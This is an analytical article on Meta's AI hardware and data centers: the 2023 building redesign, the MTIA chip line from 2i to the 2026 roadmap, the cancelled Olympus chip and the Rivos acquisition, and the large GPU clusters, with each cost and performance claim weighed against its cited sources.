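A data center takes so long to build that it could be obsolete by the time it opens, so Duong's team had to plan for hardware that did not exist yet. One job might need 1,000 accelerators and another more than 30,000. Duong thought the power use of each accelerator might rise 1.5- to 2-fold over the next four years.

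The team designed the building to be flexible. It would have fewer but denser racks, and according to DCD's *How Meta redesigned its data centers for the AI era*, a row could be two to nine times as dense as one in Meta's existing sites. Duong said the maximum might be 400 to 500 kilowatts per row, but Meta was still working on the racks.

### Air and liquid cooling

The design cools ordinary servers with air and AI hardware with direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which liquid carries heat away from a plate on top of the processor. Meta considered building sites only for AI, but Duong told DCD that 95% of its infrastructure still did other work and that AI training needed to be near stored data.

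Only a small part of each building would have direct-to-chip cooling on the first day. Meta could add more later, so it would not have to pay for equipment it might never need, but it had to plan where the AI racks could go, which it had not needed to do before. Duong admitted that preparing for both kinds of cooling also cost more and did not help with power efficiency or construction speed.

Meta's existing data centers could often use outside air or evaporating water to remove heat. According to Data Center Frontier's *Meta Previews New Data Center Design for an AI-Powered Future*, Duong said the new design would use slightly more electricity for cooling but less water, an advantage in dry regions.

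The first of the new buildings would not be ready until late 2025. In the meantime, Meta planned to install air-assisted liquid cooling in its existing buildings. This system pumps liquid in a closed loop between the chips and a heat exchanger on the back of the rack, where air from the room cools the liquid, so Meta would not have to bring new water pipes into the building.

### Simpler power and fewer generators

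In Meta's older data centers, electricity passed from a transformer through low-voltage switchgear, which divides it among circuits and can disconnect them. The new design sends power from the transformer straight to the rows of servers. This would give Meta less equipment to buy and maintain, and let it later put denser racks in the same row without overloading switchgear.

Meta also hoped to waste less power capacity. Its existing data centers used only a little over 70% of the power installed for them, but the company gave no target for the new ones. Some of the equipment it removed had allowed it to switch from one power supply to another, and having fewer alternatives could make a fault harder to work around.

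Meta also planned to install fewer diesel generators, which would save time and money, and to rely more on software to keep services running during a power cut. Duong acknowledged that this meant taking on "some unknown risk associated with software for our AI workloads". A training job can restart from a checkpoint, as jobs on RSC did. But if a job needs thousands of closely connected GPUs and its whole building loses power, Meta cannot easily move it elsewhere.

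### Forecasts of cost and speed

Before construction had started, Duong predicted that the new design would be 31% more cost-effective than the existing one and that Meta could build a full region, its term for a data center site, twice as fast.

The cost forecast is also ambiguous. Data Center Frontier described it as a 31% saving, but if Meta meant 31% more capacity for the same money, the saving per unit of capacity would be about 24%. The flexible cooling added to the cost, so any saving had to come from other changes, such as the simpler power system, fewer generators and denser racks.

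In a later interview with DCD, after work had begun on the first site, Duong said that Meta's construction partners projected that they would meet the promised schedule and might beat it. Duong hoped the buildings would last at least 15 years without a major upgrade.

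## What did Meta's later chips, clusters and data centers take from the 2023 work?

Meta based its second AI chip, MTIA 2i, closely on the first. The new chip, which Meta (2024) announced that April, kept the eight-by-eight grid of processing elements with RISC-V cores and the combination of a large shared SRAM with cheap LPDDR5 memory. Meta designed it to run code written for MTIA v1. Because engineers had already connected PyTorch to the older chip, they had live traffic running on the new one within days. Less than nine months after the first of the new chips arrived, Meta was using them to serve models in 16 regions. This history supports Patel and Wong's view that the first MTIA was mainly a way to develop software.

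### More computing power, almost the same external memory

MTIA 2i has a peak speed of 177 TFLOPS in FP16, more than three times that of MTIA v1, on a die only 1.13 times as large. A newer 5-nanometre process let Meta fit about twice as many logic gates on the chip. Each processing element does about twice as much matrix multiplication per clock cycle, and the clock runs 1.7 times as fast. Meta originally specified a 1.1 GHz clock, but Coburn and colleagues tested about 3,000 chips and found that almost as many passed at 1.35 GHz as at 1.1 GHz.

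MTIA 2i doubled the shared SRAM to 256 MB and raised its bandwidth to 2.7 TB/s, but external memory bandwidth rose only from 176 to 204.8 GB/s. To run at full speed, the chip must do about 66 FP16 operations on each byte it reads from SRAM, almost the same as MTIA v1, and about 860 on each byte from external memory, three times as many as v1. Keeping data in SRAM therefore matters even more than it did on v1.

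Meta's engineers managed this better than they had expected, serving over 95% of the dense layers' memory accesses and 40–60% of the embedding lookups from SRAM. They also adapted the models to the chip. One proposed change to a model would have pushed data out of SRAM and cut throughput by 90%, so the engineers instead added two small layers, which improved the predictions about as much as the proposed change would have.

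### What MTIA 2i saved

Coburn and colleagues reported that the models Meta had launched on MTIA 2i by 2025 had a total cost of ownership averaging 44% lower than on GPUs. This includes the cost of buying, powering and running the hardware. A server with 24 MTIA 2i chips performed about as well as Meta's server with eight GPUs.

The researchers also gave results for nine individual models. MTIA 2i did 1.33 to 2.1 times as much work as a GPU for the same total cost, but only 0.8 to 1.21 times as much for the same power. Its average performance per watt was almost exactly the same as the GPU's, so the savings came mainly from cheaper hardware. MTIA v1 had averaged 0.9 times a GPU's performance per watt, but Meta did not name the GPU in either comparison, so the two averages may have different baselines.

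Complex models had been the first chip's main weakness. MTIA 2i beat the GPU on cost for all four complex models among the nine. One of them, an important advertising model, started at half the GPU's performance for the same cost. After eight months of tuning, it reached 1.7 or 1.8 times the GPU's performance for the same cost (the paper gives both figures), even though other engineers had meanwhile made the model almost seven times as demanding. Meta had argued in 2023 that better software would help its chip catch up, and this case shows how much software could improve performance, though on better hardware.

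The cheap LPDDR5 memory has no built-in error correction, and Meta found memory errors in 24% of its first 1,700 servers. It had to correct them in the chip's memory controller, which reduced throughput by 10–15%. The published results already include this loss.

### Why Meta switched to faster memory

Meta designed MTIA 2i before ChatGPT made large language models popular, and the chip is poorly suited to them. A language model first processes the whole prompt, then generates its answer one token at a time. Coburn and colleagues tested the chip with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It produced the first token within the required 600 milliseconds but missed the target of 60 milliseconds for each later token.

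Memory bandwidth explains why. The model's parameters take up about 14 GB in 16-bit numbers, and the chip has to read nearly all of them to generate each token. At 204.8 GB/s, reading them takes about 68 milliseconds, even if the arithmetic takes no time. The SRAM can't help much because it holds less than 2% of the parameters.

Every MTIA chip since then has used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. HBM is much faster than LPDDR5, but it costs more and uses more power, so Meta avoided it in the first two generations.

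### MTIA 300, a chip for training

MTIA 300, the first MTIA chip with HBM, trains recommendation models, not language models. Meta had planned such a chip since about 2023. In slides from that time, Lapukhov and Björlin proposed a training chip that would "build on inference learnings" and move at least 1 TB of data per second to and from other chips.

Training needs this much bandwidth because hundreds of accelerators share the embedding tables and must constantly exchange vectors and gradients. On a GPU, the same circuits handle both this exchange and the training computation, so each slows the other down. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes how Meta separated the two. A 12-by-6 grid of processing elements does the training, while 16 "message engines" handle communication and add up results next to the memory. When both ran at once, large matrix multiplications slowed by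 less than 0.5%.

MTIA 300 also has twelve network interfaces inside its package, on two chiplets (small dies that work together as one chip). They provide 1.2 TB/s in total, and data no longer has to cross the PCIe link to reach the network. Meta can adjust how it divides this bandwidth between connections within a rack and connections between racks.

The processing elements still contain two RISC-V cores, a dot product engine and a reduction engine, as in MTIA 2i. Krishnamurthy and Bland claim "superior performance over general-purpose GPUs" in communication. That advantage may not extend to training as a whole, because ServeTheHome's report on Meta's Hot Chips 2026 talk described parity with GPUs at a competitive total cost.

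### The 2026 roadmap

In March 2026 Meta presented MTIA 300 together with three successors. The Spokesman-Review gave their code names: Iris, Arke and Astrid.

| Chip | Main use | Change from the previous chip | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | HBM and built-in networking | In production |
| MTIA 400 (Iris) | Recommendation and generative AI | 5 times the 8-bit computing power, 51% more HBM bandwidth | Lab tests finished |
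| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Generative AI inference | Twice the HBM bandwidth, 75% more 4-bit computing power | Due in early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | Generative AI inference | 50% more HBM bandwidth, 43% more 4-bit computing power | Due in 2027 |

Meta says HBM bandwidth increases 4.5-fold from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, and computing power 25-fold. The computing figure somewhat overstates the gain because it compares 8-bit arithmetic on MTIA 300 with less precise 4-bit arithmetic on MTIA 500.

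Meta intends to release a chip about every six months to keep up with changing models. It can replace individual chiplets without redesigning the whole chip, and MTIA 400, 450 and 500 all fit the same racks and network.

The new chips keep the general structure of MTIA v1's processing elements and its emphasis on PyTorch, but not its defining low power use. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the most advanced chip on the roadmap has a thermal design power of 1,700 watts, about 50 to 70 times that of the first MTIA.

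### Deployment in late 2026

The chips for generative AI were not yet in wide use by September 2026. In July, *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026) reported on an internal Meta memo about starting to manufacture a chip in September. The business magazine Profit (2026) identified the chip as Iris. Meta declined to comment on the specifics, according to *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026).

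Arke was at an earlier stage. Bloomberg reported on 15 September that Meta had received 12 sample chips from the manufacturer TSMC two weeks before. Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* that the chips performed within 2–3% of Meta's simulations and that engineers immediately ran models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on them. Meta planned to start using Arke in its data centers in the first half of 2027.

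Yang's (杨) Chinese-language article *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署* matches Bloomberg's details and includes more from Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering. Song said the samples showed no obvious design flaws but still needed months of debugging and optimisation. Meta expected to finish designing Astrid in about a month and to have it in data centers by the end of 2027.

Meta designs these chips with Broadcom and had committed to deploying more than 1 gigawatt of them over the next 12 months. Song expected faster growth after that unless the AI market collapsed. The July memo also set a goal of 14 gigawatts for Meta's total computing capacity in 2027. If both figures measure power the same way, the initial commitment is only about 7% of that total.

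As late as October, *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) still described MTIA as a family of chips for ranking and recommendation. That description fit the chips Meta was using at large scale, but not the ones it was about to introduce.

### Olympus and Rivos

Meta also planned Olympus, a more ambitious chip for both training and inference that was due in 2028 or 2029, but cancelled it in early 2026. Song told the September interviewer that cost was a major reason. At a scale of several gigawatts, he said, paying about 30% more for a chip just because it could do both jobs would be completely unacceptable. The argument is plausible, because a chip used only for inference gains nothing from the extra circuits needed for training.

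Other accounts give more weight to technical problems. Tech Brew (2026) relayed a report from The Information, a technology news site, that Meta had dropped Olympus after several development problems. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) wrote in SemiAnalysis' *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* that the chip's design was too aggressive and its software far from ready. Cost and technical difficulty may both have mattered, but Song had an obvious reason to emphasise cost.

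Olympus would have broken with the design that began with MTIA v1. Ma and colleagues reported that Meta planned to base it on technology from Rivos, a chip company whose processor cores worked more like Nvidia's GPUs. After the cancellation, Meta decided to keep its existing architecture through a future chip called MTIA 600. It also started another project with Rivos technology, Phoebe, whose design it hoped to send for manufacture in 2028.

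Meta bought Rivos in 2025 for what Ma and colleagues put at more than $2.5 billion. The purchase gave Meta engineers who could take over some of the work it had left to partners such as Broadcom. However, *Meta Bought Rivos to Accelerate Its AI Chip Push. It Isn’t Working* (Mann and Liu, 2026), published in The Information in June 2026, reported that Meta was struggling to make the acquisition work six months after completing it. Ma and colleagues wrote that Meta had since laid off about 30% of the Rivos engineers who joined and split the rest among existing teams.

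Before Meta completed its purchase of Rivos, Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort* cited people who said that Meta's chip programme was progressing too slowly for chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. A Meta spokesperson disputed this and said "our custom silicon work is progressing quickly".

### The chips Meta still buys

Meta never planned to rely on MTIA alone. In early 2026 it agreed to spend billions of dollars on hardware from Nvidia and AMD, and Tech Brew reported another multibillion-dollar deal for Google's AI chips (TPUs). In June Meta also agreed to use several generations of Qualcomm CPUs, according to *Qualcomm pushes into data center chips with Dragonfly lineup and Meta deal* (Hsiao, 2026).

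Recommendation models also influenced the hardware Meta bought. Nvidia's standard GB200 system has one CPU for every two GPUs, but Meta ordered a version with one CPU per GPU. Ma and colleagues wrote that the extra CPUs added cheap memory for embedding tables. They calculated that this version cost 14% more over its lifetime than the standard system and was worse for language models. Meta chose the standard configuration for the next generation, the GB300.

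AMD is making Meta a reduced version of its MI450 GPU, again mainly for recommendation. Ma and colleagues called this a mistake, arguing that Meta's language-model researchers would prefer Nvidia's next system. Their criticism is strongly worded, and they judged the hardware mostly by its value for generative AI, while Meta wanted systems that could also serve its ads and feeds.

### From the Research SuperCluster to 24,576 GPUs

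In March 2024 Meta presented two clusters, each with 24,576 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and wrote that they built on the "successes and lessons learned from RSC". Data Center Dynamics (DCD) went further and described them as "based on" the older cluster. Meta did not trace any particular component to RSC, and it changed much of the equipment:

- The servers used Grand Teton, Meta's own design, instead of Nvidia's DGX A100.
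- Storage ran on Tectonic, Meta's general storage system, and on a file system developed with the company Hammerspace.
- One cluster had an InfiniBand network like RSC's, but the other used Ethernet-based RoCE. Both had connections of 400 gigabits per second, twice the speed of RSC's.

The slides by Lapukhov and Björlin help show where the networks came from. They describe an InfiniBand design with four zones of 1,024 eight-GPU servers. As in RSC, GPUs in matching positions connect to the same group of switches. Three of these zones would hold exactly 24,576 GPUs, so Meta probably used this design for one of the clusters.

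The Ethernet design in the slides joins eight copies of a network that Meta had used since 2021 to train recommendation models. Each copy connects about 4,000 GPUs. Meta trained Llama 3, its most important language model at the time, on its Ethernet cluster, so the network used for that model was probably based more on recommendation systems than on RSC.

Meta still had to tune the new networks, despite its experience with RSC. In early tests, the large clusters reached from 10% to 90% of the expected communication speed. Meta changed its scheduling software to place jobs on servers close to one another and adjusted how data travelled through the network, after which speeds stayed above 90%.

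Meta also wrote that it could now save checkpoints from thousands of GPUs in hundreds of milliseconds, far below the roughly ten-second target that Kokolis and colleagues calculated for a 12,000-GPU job on RSC. Ma and colleagues reported that Meta had added eight extra storage drives to each Grand Teton server for checkpoints, but that model teams used them much less than expected.

### The buildings

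In 2023 Meta planned to use air-assisted liquid cooling only until its new buildings were ready in late 2025. In March 2026 it was still offering this cooling with MTIA 400 racks so that it could install them quickly in older data centers. The racks can also use a building's own liquid cooling, as Meta planned in its 2023 design.

Lapukhov and Björlin's slides on Meta's plans for data centers from 2025 onward show eight zones of 8 megawatts each, 64 megawatts in total, with liquid cooling and a shared network for language models and recommendation. This combination closely resembles the building Alan Duong presented in May 2023, but the slides do not name any site.

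Duong forecast that power per accelerator might rise 1.5- to 2-fold in four years. With Nvidia's H100, which uses up to 700 watts, as a rough baseline, that would mean 1,050 to 1,400 watts by 2027. Meta's most advanced planned chip exceeds that range, at 1,700 watts. A rack of 72 such chips would need about 122 kilowatts for the chips alone, so Duong's suggested maximum of 400 to 500 kilowatts per row would be enough for only three or four of these racks.

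The number of accelerators in each cluster grew even faster. Duong's team had planned for jobs that might need more than 30,000 accelerators, and the clusters from 2024 were below that. But in July 2025 Zuckerberg announced Prometheus, a cluster of about 1 gigawatt in Ohio planned for 2026, and Hyperion, a site in Louisiana that could grow to 5 gigawatts over several years. Even at 1,700 watts each, 30,000 chips would use only 51 megawatts, about a twentieth of Prometheus's planned power and a hundredth of Hyperion's. The size of the two sites does not show whether Meta based their buildings on the 2023 design.

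Meta's overall expansion doesn't show whether Duong's predictions of 31% better cost-effectiveness and construction in half the time came true either. Profit reported that Meta added 1 gigawatt of capacity in the first half of 2026, expected to add another 5.5 gigawatts by the end of the year and might spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure that year. These totals cover different kinds of buildings, and the spending includes the chips inside them. Testing the predictions would require comparing the cost and construction time of a finished site with those of a similar site built to the older design.
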